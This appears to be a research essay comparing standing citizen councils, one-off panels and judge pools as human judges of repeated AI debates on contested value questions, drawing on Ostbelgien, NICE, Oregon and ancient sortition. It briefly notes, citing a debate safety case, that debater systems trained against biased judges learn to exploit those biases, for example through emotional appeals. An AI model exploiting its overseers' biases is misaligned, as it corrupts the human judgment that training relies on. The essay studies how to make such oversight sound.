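# Standing Citizen Councils or One-Off Panels as Judges of Repeated AI Debates

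## The task: citizen judges for a long series of AI debates

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which side wins. Researchers designed it so that people could supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. Most experiments so far use questions with a known answer, such as whether a medical claim is true. Other questions depend on values about which people reasonably disagree, and ordinary citizens chosen by lot might judge those debates. Anyone who plans to run hundreds of them must decide whether to bring in new citizens each time or keep a standing council whose members change gradually.

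### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate for tasks where a person may miss a subtle flaw in an AI system's work. A second system that gains from finding the flaw can point it out. Both systems see the question and each states an answer, then they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge, who might be told to favour whichever system said the most useful true thing, reads the whole exchange and names a winner. Because one side's win is the other's loss, neither gains by ignoring a weakness in the opponent's case.

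Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. A judge who stopped there would pick Bali because it sounds warmer. The Alaska side then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the Bali side replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They could have raised dozens of other points about beaches, cost or the season. Irving and colleagues argue that a short exchange can still be informative because strong debaters will each choose their best line, much as a single game of Go between strong players is evidence of who is better. Their argument assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as a question for experiment.

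In the 2018 version, each system picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one. Later experiments usually assign opposite answers so that the judge always has a real choice. Irving and colleagues saw it as an advantage of their version that neither system has to defend a falsehood. This matters less when the dispute is about values, since a debater can argue either side without saying anything false.

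Transcripts in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) show what judging a debate involves. In one, the debaters argue over whether a character in a short story had the right to claim an asteroid because of common law or because her grandfather had bought it. They quote passages from the story, which are highlighted to show the judge that they are genuine, and the judge states a probability for each answer after every round. Judges could be very confident in the wrong answer, and in one transcript the judge gave it a probability of 99 per cent.

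The verdict is the judges' decision on one debate. In training, the winning system earns a reward, and over many debates both systems learn to argue in ways that win. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human judges' verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. The habits of a few dozen people can therefore shape thousands of verdicts they never saw.

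In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider how good the judges have to be. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs depends on human judges rewarding correct answers reliably enough. Random mistakes should cancel out over the course of training because they push in no consistent direction, but systematic mistakes will not. If judges as a body fall for emotional appeals, training will produce systems that make them. Buhl and colleagues leave open how many judges are needed and of what type. They also limit the sketch to questions about AI research and exclude value judgements, so one of the most detailed arguments for debate does not cover the questions on which citizens would have most to contribute.

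### Questions with no answer key

Suppose a competent adult asks an AI assistant to help plan a solo climb without ropes. The climb is legal but may well be fatal. One debater argues that the assistant should help, because the choice belongs to the climber and a careful plan is safer than a careless one. The other argues that it should refuse, because some people who ask will overrate their skill and their families will bear the loss. Debate can clear up many factual questions, such as how often climbers of this kind die and whether refusal sends them to worse advice. But even if both sides agree on the facts, the judges still have to weigh the climber's freedom to run their own life against preventing a death, and they can't look up the answer. If the climber falls, a judge who voted to help can consistently maintain that the decision was the climber's to make.

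A contested value question is one whose answer depends on values people reasonably dispute, so no later fact shows a verdict right or wrong. Public controversy alone does not make a question contested in this sense. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had people judge disputed statements about COVID-19, but scientific articles supplied the answers, so the study could measure accuracy. Judges were right 70.1 per cent of the time after a debate, against 60.0 per cent after hearing a single AI adviser. Nobody could compute such figures for the question about the climber.

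In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) anticipated this problem. They wrote that without a source of truth, there is no way to measure whether a debate produced the correct answer, and they expected some moral disagreements to survive any amount of information and reflection. They were reassured that when a question hinges on such a disagreement, an AI system can usually hold back or return the matter to people for more deliberation. But in the climbing case, one of the two sides wants the assistant to hold back, so refusing takes that side's position, and someone eventually has to decide whether that position is right.

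The same thing happens in offices. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) tests AI agents whose training in preventing harm conflicts with an employer's instructions to keep matters internal. The employer may want the agent to comply, while the regulator may want it to report wrongdoing, and the study treats neither response as the single correct one.

Without an answer key, the advice to find more accurate judges is meaningless, and it matters much more who the judges are. Researchers have noted this problem more often than they have addressed it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, concludes that the question of whose values remains under-examined. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, similarly objects that the standard definition of the problem does not specify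 whose values. At UK AISI, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list plural and contested values among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Yet the institute's agenda for research on pooling raters' judgements, *Cognitive Science*, assumes that every output has a quality someone could in theory know.

One proposal for filling the blank is sortition, which means choosing people for a public task by lot, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population. Fortune (2023) published an early version for AI, with a global assembly running alongside local ones. Advocates argue more generally in *Why focus on deliberative processes?* that people chosen by lot reflect the public, have no donors or re-election to worry about, and get time, briefings and guided discussion before they decide. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* adds that AI affects everybody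 but nobody can take part in every decision, so a lottery lets the responsibility rotate.

Quotas make people's chances of selection only roughly equal, though advocates often promise everyone an equal chance. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, use a selection method from real citizens' assemblies that makes the smallest individual chance as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Volunteers who match on every quota characteristic get the same chance, but those from groups that seldom volunteer get a better one. A lottery also selects only the people, so someone else must choose the question. *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, a study of citizen juries on AI ethics, found that the process narrowed the range of problems jurors could raise and discouraged unfamiliar ways of thinking about them.

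### Panel, council and pool

A one-off panel is drawn by lot for one debate or a short batch of debates, then dissolved. Its nearest model is the citizens' jury. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) describes such a jury as 12 to 24 people, representative of an area's demographics, who deliberate for two to seven days, generally on one clearly framed set of questions. According to the same framework, a jury can fall into groupthink and may be too small to reflect the range of public opinion.

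A standing council is a body drawn by lot that continues indefinitely while new members replace old ones. Members who join at the same time form an intake. Rotation is the planned replacement of members. The designer controls it by setting the term length, the share of members replaced at each change, and any bar on former members returning. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, already has a permanent citizens' council.

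The judge pool falls between the two. It is a large group drawn by lot for a fixed period, from which the organisers draw a new small panel for each debate.

A hypothetical workload shows how much the designs differ. A developer needs verdicts on 300 debates a year, with 24 judges on each. Each one-off panel judges ten debates. The council has 24 seats and year-long terms, with eight members replaced every four months. The pool has 240 members who serve for the year.

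| Design | Different people serving in the year | Debates judged by each person |
|---|---|---|
| One-off panels | 720 | 10 |
| Judge pool | 240 | 30 on average |
| Standing council | 40 | 300 over a full term |

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, a person judging alone took about 11 minutes per session. At that pace, ten debates take less than two hours and 300 take 55 hours, not counting discussion among members. Someone who hears 300 debates may recognise tricks that a newcomer would miss, but is also a fixed target for anyone who wants to sway the results.

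### Averaged verdicts and verdicts that settle a rule

The choice among these designs depends on how the verdicts are used. A developer may average hundreds or thousands of verdicts into a training signal, in which case no single one matters much. Alternatively, each verdict may set a rule that governs every later conversation until someone revises it. For example, the judges might decide that the assistant should help competent adults with legal but dangerous pursuits and state the risks plainly.

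Buhl and colleagues similarly distinguish low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions can do only limited damage and the average is what counts, from high-stakes settings, where a few can do great harm. The parallel is loose, because a slight bias repeated across thousands of training verdicts could do as much damage as one bad rule.

If every batch goes to a new panel, one panel's chance surplus of thrill-seekers will tend to offset another's surplus of worriers when the judgments are averaged, but a standing council's surplus skews the results until the members leave. Sana and colleagues faced a similar problem when they trained models on the preferences of a single panel drawn by lot. They note that relying on one panel can make training noisier, and that averaging over several independently drawn panels could in principle reduce the noise.

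When a verdict settles a rule, nothing offsets the accidents of one group's membership, and they become policy. It helps if the judges have time to deliberate, give reasons that outsiders can examine and understand the rules already in force. Council members may remember why they adopted an earlier rule, whereas a new panel has to read about it. Rule-setting is also closer to what citizens' assemblies already do. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies can develop sound norms about safety and responsibility, but are a poor choice for diagnosing a technical incident, which calls for speed and specialist knowledge. That argument supports having citizens decide the climbing rule more strongly than it supports having them produce hundreds of training verdicts, which looks more like shift work than an assembly's work.

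### The designer's decisions and the evidence for them

The designer must first decide who judges. An assistant with users in sixty countries has no obvious electorate, so the designer has to choose which population to draw judges from. The designer must then decide on quotas, the size of the group, and whether members vote separately or after discussion. Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might do better than one judge. Irving and Askell added that majority voting amplifies whatever lean the judges have, including a lean towards the worse answer. Quotas can also limit the size of the group. When Sana and colleagues set them on seven characteristics with a 10 per cent tolerance, the largest panel their pool could supply was 145 people.

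The designer next decides how long the judges serve, which for a council means setting the rotation. Then the designer decides which questions they will judge, and whoever writes those questions has a good deal of power over the answers. The climbing question mixes facts with values, so someone has to separate the two, or at least make sure that the judges do not use a vote about freedom to settle a dispute about accident rates.

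Checks come last because they depend on everything before them. Accuracy scores are unavailable, so the designer needs substitutes. One is matched debates, which are different debates written to raise the same issue at the same strength, so that the designer can compare judges over time or between groups. They can reveal drift, which occurs when judges change how they decide comparable debates over time without a matching change in the public.

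As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial in which citizens drawn by lot judge AI debates, under any of the three designs, so the evidence for these decisions has to be indirect. Debate experiments show how people judge AI arguments, though mostly on factual questions and with participants who were not drawn by lot. Existing citizen bodies have real lotteries, terms and turnover, but their members hear human witnesses and write recommendations. Calculation can show what a given panel size or turnover implies, if its assumptions hold.

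Some recent studies cover parts of this task. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) includes a set-up in which several judges deliberate over a debate, but these judges are AI models instructed to hold an assigned belief and, in one variant, to adopt a demographic profile. Sana and colleagues used real people and a real lottery, but no debates. They took a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, drew a 145-person panel from the raters to match US demographics, and trained small language models on that panel's preferences alone. They trained other models on the preferences of all the raters, either weighted by each rater's chance of selection or unweighted. They then compared the models' behaviour with 75 principles that a separate representative panel of Americans had drawn up. The model trained on the panel ranked first under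 all six ranking methods, and the weighted version beat the unweighted one.

That is decent evidence that the choice of judges affects what a model learns, but the setup was quite different from a citizens' panel. The raters scored replies individually and never deliberated, and because the researchers did not filter the pool by country, a panel built to look like the United States included people from elsewhere. The panel was also drawn once, from ratings already collected, so the result helps with deciding who should judge but not how long they should serve.

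## How permanent citizen bodies divide the work

The permanent citizens' council in Ostbelgien, which first met in September 2019, chooses questions, and a temporary assembly drawn by lot for each question works out the answer. Anyone planning a standing council for AI debates will probably look there first, but that council would do different work from Ostbelgien's permanent one. The evidence in this section comes from these and other citizen bodies, whose members listen to people, not AI systems.

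### The council, the assemblies and the secretary

Niessen and Reuchamps (2020), in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament*, give the fullest account of the Ostbelgien system. Both were among the experts who proposed it, so they know it well but are not neutral. Ostbelgien has only about 77,000 inhabitants but has its own parliament, which passed the founding decree on 25 February 2019. Chwalisz (2019), in *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy*, called the council the first of its kind written into law.

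The council has 24 members. Under the 2019 decree they serve for 18 months, and eight leave every six months. A lottery among former members of the temporary assemblies fills the vacant seats. The council elects a president for six months, alternating between a man and a woman. The president prepares and chairs the meetings and has no other power. Members try to reach consensus. If several attempts fail, a two-thirds majority of those present can decide, and without that majority the matter waits until the next meeting.

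In 2019 there were too few former assembly members to fill the first council, so its members came from three sources. Each of the six parties in parliament appointed one member, and these appointees had to leave first. Another six came from a 2017 citizens' panel on childcare, and the other 12 came from a lottery among the general public.

Once a year, after the government has announced its plans, the council decides which topics the next assemblies will discuss. The original decree allowed for one to three assemblies a year. Two council members, a parliamentary group, the government or 100 residents could suggest a topic, but the council was free to choose among the suggestions. The council then writes the exact question, for which two-thirds of its members must be present. It also sets the assembly's size, length, programme and budget, appoints the facilitators, and selects the experts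 and interest groups who will speak.

An assembly has 25 to 50 members, drawn from the municipal population registers and balanced by age, gender, place of residence and social background. Anyone aged 16 or over can take part, including foreign residents, if they hold no political office. The council can exclude someone with a very large personal interest in the topic, but that person may appeal to parliament's bureau, the body that runs its business. Like the council, the assembly aims for consensus, but its rule when consensus fails is stricter. Four-fifths of the members must be present, and four-fifths of those present must agree. Anyone who votes against a recommendation can attach a dissenting text.

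A permanent secretary organises the lotteries, prepares the briefing material and manages the money, which gives one official considerable influence over both bodies. The council supervises the secretary's work, but parliament's secretary general appoints the secretary.

Parliament must answer every recommendation. Members of the assembly present their recommendations to a parliamentary committee in public. The committee and the responsible minister then write an opinion stating whether and how they will carry out each one, with reasons for any they reject. They discuss this opinion with the assembly's members at a second public session and report on progress at a third within a year. Between sessions, the council keeps track of politicians' promises.

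### Why the designers separated the two bodies

The proposal came from G1000, a Belgian organisation that promotes citizen deliberation. It brought experts to Eupen, the region's capital, for three days in July 2018. Niessen and Reuchamps recall long arguments there about whether to have one citizen body or several, who should choose the topics, and who should write the recommendations.

G1000's *Proposal for a model of permanent citizen involvement in the policy-making* (2018) presents the experts' division of work as a separation of powers, meant to keep the people who set the agenda from also deciding what to recommend. newDemocracy, an Australian organisation that took part in the design, likewise stresses in *Ostbelgien Model (Belgium)* (2019) that the two bodies operate independently.

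The experts stated this principle in a single sentence, but the earlier example of an AI assistant asked to help plan a climb without ropes shows what could go wrong without it. Council members who care most about personal freedom might ask whether the assistant should ever refuse to help with a legal activity, while those who care most about preventing deaths might ask whether it should ever help with an activity that often kills. If the same members then judged the debate, they would be answering a question they had worded to suit themselves. A slanted question can still mislead a separate panel, but the panel's members have no stake in the wording and can complain about it.

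G1000's other argument for a permanent body was continuity. An assembly that dissolves after a few weekends can't prepare the next one or check a year later whether ministers kept their word. The experts wanted council members to come from earlier assemblies because former participants would know how an assembly works from experience rather than from what others told them.

The experts also wanted short terms of one year, with eight of the 24 members replaced every four months, the same rotation as in the hypothetical debate council described earlier. They warned that with very long terms, members would become too much like elected politicians, a few citizens would accumulate power, and many people would refuse such a heavy commitment. The proposal cites no measurements to support these predictions. But the experts were worried about entrenchment even in a body that would only set the agenda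 and follow up the results, so they would have had more reason to worry about a council that also delivered the verdicts.

Ostbelgien's designers assumed that a council member would work ten days a year, two choosing topics and eight on everything else. Judging 300 short debates would take the 55 hours estimated earlier, which is seven or eight working days, before any discussion. A council that judged everything would therefore use up most of the time the designers thought they could ask of a volunteer, leaving its members little time to choose questions or check how their verdicts were used.

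The same budget allows a rough comparison of costs. At €50 a day for each member, G1000 estimated that the council would cost €32,000 a year for 240 person-days, or about €133 per person-day. An assembly of 25 people meeting for four days would cost €23,102, or about €231 per person-day. Neither figure includes the secretary's salary. A professional facilitator, paid for ten days, accounts for almost all of the difference per person-day. So fresh panels look expensive in this model mainly because each one needs a skilled facilitator and time to prepare. Panels that only read short debates and vote might need much less of either.

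This does not prove that separation works better than a single body would. Ostbelgien has never tried a single body, and no similar region has adopted one that would allow a comparison. The case for separation rests on a familiar constitutional argument and on the system having run for years.

### What the assemblies have produced

The first assembly, on working conditions and patient care in the health sector, met in February 2020 and soon had to stop because of the pandemic. According to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, later assemblies discussed inclusive education, affordable housing, digitalisation, the integration of immigrants and pupils' skills. The seventh discussed how to make old age in the region attractive and rewarding, and the Parliament of the German-speaking Community lists the assembly's recommendations under the date 8 November 2025. The region's public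 broadcaster, BRF, reported in *Achte Bürgerversammlung startet* that about 30 citizens sat in the eighth assembly, on land use. They handed over about 13 recommendations after five working meetings, according to BRF's *13 Empfehlungen*. The council has invited residents to suggest and vote on topics for the autumn 2027 assembly, according to BRF's *Bürgerrat Ostbelgien sucht neue Themen für Bürgerversammlung 2027*.

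Parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, whole or in modified form, according to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*. Seven of the care assembly's 14 recommendations had some effect, such as scholarships for nursing students and relatives' councils in care homes. The housing assembly was the most productive, with 20 proposals that led to changes.

That is a respectable record for a body with no power to compel anyone, but the count probably overstates it. The account draws partly on the secretary who runs the process, and some changes it attributes to the assemblies, such as an average pay rise of about 12 per cent in the care sector, may have had other causes. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, who have observed the system since it began, add in *The Ostbelgien Model* (2025) that early assemblies often recommended things that already existed to some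 degree. Other proposals were too vague to become law. The organisers responded by encouraging citizens to explain their reasons more fully, so that politicians could act on the aim even when the wording was unusable.

The same advice would apply to AI debates whose verdicts settle a rule. If the judges only vote that the assistant should help the climber, a developer can't tell whether the climber's age, the legality of the climb or the detailed safety plan persuaded them. The developer needs their reasons to apply the rule to a request about free diving.

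One episode shows a benefit and a problem of using new people each time. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* reports that an assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools in 2022 and a later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025. The later group could go further without anyone having to reverse an earlier vote of their own. But outsiders can't tell whether the public had changed its mind about phones or the second lottery happened to pick stricter people. A developer who asked two panels the same question about an AI system and got different answers would have the same difficulty.

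### How the council's role has changed

A council member with an 18-month term could help to choose a topic and leave before parliament had finished with it. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model* puts a complete cycle at close to two years. The sixth assembly's recommendations reached parliament on 19 November 2024, and the full chamber adopted the final report on 30 March 2026, according to the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss III* chronicle.

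Parliament has since amended the decree. Pesch reported for BRF that the amendment aligned the length of council terms with the assemblies, and Velghe and colleagues say that a third of the council now changes after each assembly. Parliament also dropped the target of one to three assemblies a year, because following up several at once overburdened the staff and the council. It settled on five per parliamentary term, or about one a year. If the council does replace a third of its members after each assembly, a full term now lasts about three years, twice the length in the original decree and three times what G1000 proposed.

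The council also does more than the decree required. Originally, members were to receive written reports on what had happened to each recommendation. Velghe and colleagues found that council members now arrange informal meetings with ministers and sit in on committee sessions, partly to make sure politicians understand what the citizens intended. This seems sensible, since the assembly has dispersed and somebody has to answer questions about its text. But it means a permanent body increasingly interprets the decisions of people who are no longer there. The equivalent in a debate programme would be a standing group that turns panels' verdicts into detailed rules for an AI system, and those rules can differ greatly from what the panels decided.

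The council has lost some control over the agenda, because at least one topic must now come from parliament's bureau. According to Pesch's report, the council may choose from three suggestions. Parliament wanted citizens' advice on matters it was about to deal with anyway, which makes the advice more likely to be useful. Velghe and colleagues caution, however, that parliament's influence over topics needs watching. Residents can now propose topics more easily, since suggestions no longer need 100 signatures, which they rarely got.

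### Criticisms of the model

The oldest complaint is that the citizens have too little power. G1000 offered parliament three levels of commitment. At the lowest, politicians would answer each recommendation in writing. The middle level added a public discussion with the citizens. At the highest, which G1000 preferred, a recommendation backed by 80 per cent of the assembly would go to parliament's lawyers, who would help turn it into a draft decree for a vote. Parliament chose something close to the middle level.

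In the debate before the vote, Vivant (2019), a small opposition party, said it feared the model would become a very sophisticated consultative council, and reminded the other parties that they had seemed to favour the experts' stronger option. The Christian Democrats, the largest opposition party, had objected for the opposite reason and preferred assemblies called when needed. All the parties still voted for the decree.

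Belgian constitutional law limits how much more power parliament could have given the assemblies, because elected members must remain free to decide for themselves. Clarenne points out in *The German-language citizens' dialogue from a legal perspective* that the assemblies cannot make decisions but do have new procedural rights against parliament, although the constitutional basis for these rights is uncertain. A private AI developer does not face this constraint. It could promise in advance to adopt any verdict that passed a set threshold, or it could ignore every verdict without giving a reason. It would have to write its own version of parliament's duty to reply.

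Niessen and Reuchamps helped to design the project, but they criticize how it came about. Politicians and experts started, designed and implemented it, and the public had neither asked for it nor contributed to the design. They call this a paradox, because a model of citizen participation was conceived without citizen participation. They also thought parliament would find it politically difficult to leave recommendations without any follow-up. Half of the care assembly's proposals have had an effect, so that prediction has held up reasonably well.

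The region's small size also limits what others can learn from it. Most of its politicians have other jobs and meet constituents informally, and parliament's staff can run one assembly a year with one secretary. The hypothetical debate programme would need 30 one-off panels a year, and no council could work with each of them as closely as Ostbelgien's does with its one assembly. But much of the work in Ostbelgien is negotiating with ministers afterwards, which the debate programme would not need because its verdicts would be averaged into a training signal.

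### Three other arrangements

In 2002 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on the treatments that England's health service should provide, set up a Citizens Council of 30 people to consider the value questions behind its decisions. Members served for up to three years, and NICE replaced about a third of them each year. It recruited them through open applications and then selected for a mix of backgrounds, so the selection was not a true lottery. NICE chose the questions, and the members heard witnesses over two or three days and produced a report.

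Of these bodies, the Citizens Council comes closest to a standing council that judges contested value questions. Its members considered questions such as whether age should affect access to treatment, and whether to spend more than usual to save an identifiable person in immediate danger (the "rule of rescue"). In 2006, most members favoured some version of that rule. The council's role was advisory, and NICE declined to adopt the rule, reasoning that other patients would lose treatment as a result.

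Celia Davies, Margaret Wetherell and Elizabeth Barnett observed the council's early meetings and reported on them in *Citizens at the Centre* (2006). They found that real deliberation among the members was hard to achieve and depended heavily on how the organisers arranged the sessions. Because they studied only the first years, the book offers little evidence about what happens to people who serve a full term. NICE later replaced the council with NICE Listens, a programme that recruits a new group of participants for each topic. The change suggests that NICE could do without a continuing membership, though it doesn't prove that the standing council failed.

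Of these bodies, Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review most resembles a debate. When citizens propose a law for a public vote, a panel of roughly 20 to 24 randomly selected voters, balanced to resemble the electorate, spends several days examining it. Campaigners for and against the measure present their cases and answer questions, and the panel also hears from independent experts. It then writes a one-page statement, which the state prints in the pamphlet sent to every voter. Each measure gets a new panel, and a state commission whose members include former panellists provides continuity.

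John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues have evaluated the reviews since they began in 2010. They found that voters who read the statements knew more about the measures, and that a critical statement could reduce support. In 2010 the panel opposed a measure on mandatory prison sentences by 21 votes to 3. People who read its statement in a survey experiment became much less favourable to the measure, but it still passed. The Oregon evidence gives some reason to think that newcomers can follow an adversarial argument within a few days. It is weaker evidence about ten-minute AI debates. Human campaigners also have reputations in the state to protect, which may restrain them.

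Paris's permanent Citizens' Assembly, created in 2021, combines the tasks that Ostbelgien separates. Its 100 residents, drawn by lot to serve for about a year, both choose a subject and write the proposal. In 2024 the city council adopted the assembly's bill on homelessness, a stronger result than a reply with reasons. But the assembly deals with very few subjects in a term, so its members have little chance to develop settled habits of deciding.

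The rules of the regional parliament in Brussels instead provide for joint committees of 15 members of parliament and 45 citizens, with a new group of citizens drawn by lot for each issue. The politicians who must act on the recommendations help to write them, which may make action more likely but exposes the citizens to experienced persuaders. Velghe and colleagues think the Ostbelgien system is more secure than those in Brussels and Wallonia, because a decree obliges the authorities to keep holding assemblies after an election.

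| Body | Members and term | Who chooses the question | What members produce | Results and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostbelgien council | 24; 18 months under the 2019 decree | The council, with a growing role for parliament | Questions and follow-up | Active in follow-up; heavy workload |
| Ostbelgien assemblies | 25–50; one topic | The council | Recommendations | 41 adopted from the first four; some vague or redundant |
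| NICE Citizens Council | 30; up to three years, a third replaced yearly | NICE | Reports on value questions | Deliberation depended on the organisers; NICE later recruited by topic |
| Oregon review | About 20–24; several days | Petitioners, then the commission selects measures | A statement for voters | Readers learned more about the measures |
| Paris assembly | 100; about a year | The assembly | A citizens' bill | City council adopted the 2024 bill |
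| Brussels committees | 45 citizens and 15 politicians; one issue | Parliament, with proposals from residents | Joint recommendations | Less secure than Ostbelgien, according to Velghe and colleagues |

### Recurring public panels on AI

AI developers and research groups have begun to consult the public repeatedly, though none of them appears to use a standing council drawn by lot. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, runs Global Dialogues, which asks about a thousand people in many countries questions about AI in each round. Meta has held several Community Forums with Stanford University, where participants discuss proposals in small groups and question experts before completing a survey. In 2025 OpenAI asked about a thousand people to compare possible answers from its models and used the results to review its written rules for model behaviour.

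Participants in these exercises do not judge debates between two AI systems. The organisers recruit new participants for each round and generally write the questions themselves, so the exercises resemble Ostbelgien's temporary assemblies without the council that sets their agenda. A developer could add such a council without changing how its panels work. The developer could draw 24 people by lot from those who had served on earlier panels, and let them choose the next questions, check the wording and ask what the developer did with the last set of verdicts.

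## Setting the term, the turnover and the bar on return

The designer of a standing council can set the length of the term, the share of members replaced at a time and the bar on return independently. The length of the term limits how much experience members gain and how long an outsider can try to influence them. The share replaced at each change determines how much experience the council loses at once. A bar on return stops members from making a career of judging, or from trying to please the organisers in the hope of another term.

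Suppose a 24-member council judges ten debates a month, or 120 a year, compared with 300 a year in the earlier example. Members serve for 18 months and eight of them leave every six months, as in Ostbelgien under the 2019 decree. A full term then covers 180 debates, or 33 hours of judging at 11 minutes each, plus any discussion. No debate experiment appears to have tested whether such a term is too long or too short. The available guidance comes from arithmetic, historical lotteries and proposals for legislatures chosen by lot.

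### Rotation in Athens and Florence

In ancient Athens, a Council of 500 oversaw the administration and prepared business for the Assembly, where any citizen could speak. Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution* describes a lottery that chose fifty men from each of ten tribes, and another that set the order in which the tribes presided. According to Owen and Smith's *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate* (2018), which draws on the historian Mogens Herman Hansen and others, a councillor served for one year, and nobody could serve more than twice in his life. Fifty members at a time ran the main business for a tenth of the year, with a new chairman drawn by lot every day. Owen and Smith see the lottery and the quick rotation as a response to tyranny and to aristocratic families' struggles for power. Short terms limited how long a family could benefit from winning over a councillor or chairman.

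Athenians could hold most other civil offices only once, but they probably made an exception for the Council because it was so large. It needed 500 men aged 30 or over every year, and historians usually put the whole citizen body at around 30,000 in the fourth century BC. Owen and Smith repeat an estimate that roughly a third of all citizens served on the Council at some point. Aristotle attributes a different rule to the early lawgiver Draco, under which nobody could hold office twice until everyone else had had a turn. Historians doubt that the constitution he describes ever existed.

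Generals were another exception. The Athenians elected them, and a successful general could win re-election year after year. A scheme from the oligarchic revolution of 411 BC, which Aristotle also records, made the same two exceptions to a rule against holding any office more than once. The Athenians usually rotated people quickly through jobs they thought any citizen could do, and let people gain experience in jobs where a novice could lose a war. The designer of a debate council has to decide whether judging is more like the first kind of job or the second.

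Athens drew 6,000 jurors a year, then held further draws on the day of each court to decide who would sit in which courtroom. Each court sat for a single day. Jurors kept their status for a year, but nobody could tell in advance which case a juror would hear, so it was hard to know whom to bribe. The judge pool works the same way.

Florence used much shorter terms for its highest offices. From the fourteenth century it drew the names of its priors, the city's chief magistrates, from bags, and a new group took office every two months. After a man served, he and his close relatives had to wait before any of them could serve. According to Owen and Smith, Italian cities adopted lotteries as a defence against faction and unstable coalitions. The rule about relatives fits that purpose, because Florentine politics was organised around families and replacing a man with his brother would have changed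 little.

These rules did not keep power from concentrating. Officials first decided whose names were fit to go into the bags, and Nicolai Rubinstein showed in *The Government of Florence under the Medici* (1966) how the Medici controlled the city by controlling those officials. The family dominated Florence for sixty years from 1434, even though the priors changed every two months. Aristotle reports that Athens moved the lottery for some offices from the local districts to the larger tribes because the districts had been selling the posts. Rotation does little good if the wrong people control the list, so an AI developer that compiles its own list of eligible citizens should expect suspicion.

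### The dispute over long terms

The modern argument about terms concerns legislatures. In *Legislature by Lot*, John Gastil and Erik Olin Wright propose that a chamber drawn by lot share power with an elected one, and they offer two versions. In one, members serve two years and may stay for another two. In the other, members serve five years, and about a fifth leave each year. Gastil and Wright reject the few days or weekends of a typical citizens' assembly because they think only a lasting body has time to weigh policies against one another and work out large reforms. Longer terms would also let members gain experience, and overlapping terms would ensure that newcomers always had experienced colleagues to work with.

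In *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, Guerrero (2021) would replace the US Congress with about thirty bodies, each responsible for one area such as health or trade. Each body would have 300 members serving three-year terms, with 100 leaving every year. According to Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, his 2024 book raises the membership to 450 but keeps the three-year term. Guerrero expects members to become competent largely because they deal with one subject and hear from experts before they decide. In *Lottocracy*, a review of the book, Greene (2026) complains that he says too little about how a group of novices develops its abilities over time. She suggests that some groups might do better to learn slowly if the process improves their judgement.

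In reply to Gastil and Wright, Owen and Smith argue that in a small chamber, members who serve for years and keep the committee seats they like will gain influence over the rest. Lobbyists and the media will learn who those members are and concentrate on them. Members chosen by lot also have no party to keep some watch over their conduct, as elected politicians do. Owen and Smith also object to letting the chamber set its own agenda, because members would have a reason to form alliances to get their favourite issues taken up, and those who lose may take little interest in the issues that win.

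Their alternative is modelled on the Athenian courts. A pool of about 6,000 citizens would serve for one or two years, and each issue would go to an assembly of 150 to 300 people drawn from the pool. An assembly would need no more than about 25 days, and its members would have to sit out the next session. Smith and Owen return to the argument in *Rotation, task definition and an increased membership*, part of a debate about a European citizens' assembly. They warn that if a single body handled many issues, supporters of different proposals would soon start trading support.

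Although Guerrero proposes three-year terms, he also relies on rotation to prevent corruption. He argues that anyone buying influence would have to keep buying new members. Owen and Smith still criticise his scheme for lacking rapid rotation, because they have in mind jurors who served for a day, whereas he is comparing his members with politicians who may be useful to a lobbyist for decades.

In a chapter of Gastil and Wright's *Legislature by Lot* (2019), the book that grew out of the proposal, Dimitri Courant observes that every political system based on sortition has so far used short mandates and regular rotation. He adds that a more enduring chamber would be a bold departure, but that a fully functioning legislature might need one. Nobody has tried longer terms, so there is no record of them failing. Athens also relied on very large juries and on breaking up aristocratic networks, so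 we can't tell how much protection came from rotation alone.

Owen and Smith's claim about agendas has a further weakness. In 2018 they could find no example of a body chosen by lot that set agendas effectively, but they also said that the Athenian Council prepared the Assembly's work. Ostbelgien's council began choosing topics in 2019. In their later piece, Smith and Owen accept that former jurors might set agendas for new juries, as happens in Ostbelgien.

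### Judging is a narrower job

Members of a debate council would read two cases and decide which was better. They would not draft laws or balance a budget, and they need not choose the questions. Gastil and Wright's main reason for long terms therefore applies much less to them, since it depends on trade-offs between policies and the time it takes to design reforms. Owen and Smith concede that a body may need small size, long service and specialisation to set its own agenda, but a council that only gives verdicts would not need them for that reason.

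Advocates of sortition have discussed whether judging a proposal takes less skill than writing one. *Lottery and Legislative Powers* (2010), a reply to Yoram Gat, reports his view that a responsible veto requires precisely the skills needed to draft and revise legislation. Its author had been reluctant to let citizens on one-year terms draft legislation. If Gat is right, debate judges need as much preparation as legislators. That seems unlikely, since people can often see which of two plans is worse without being able to write a third. AI debate also assumes that people can judge proposals they couldn't have written.

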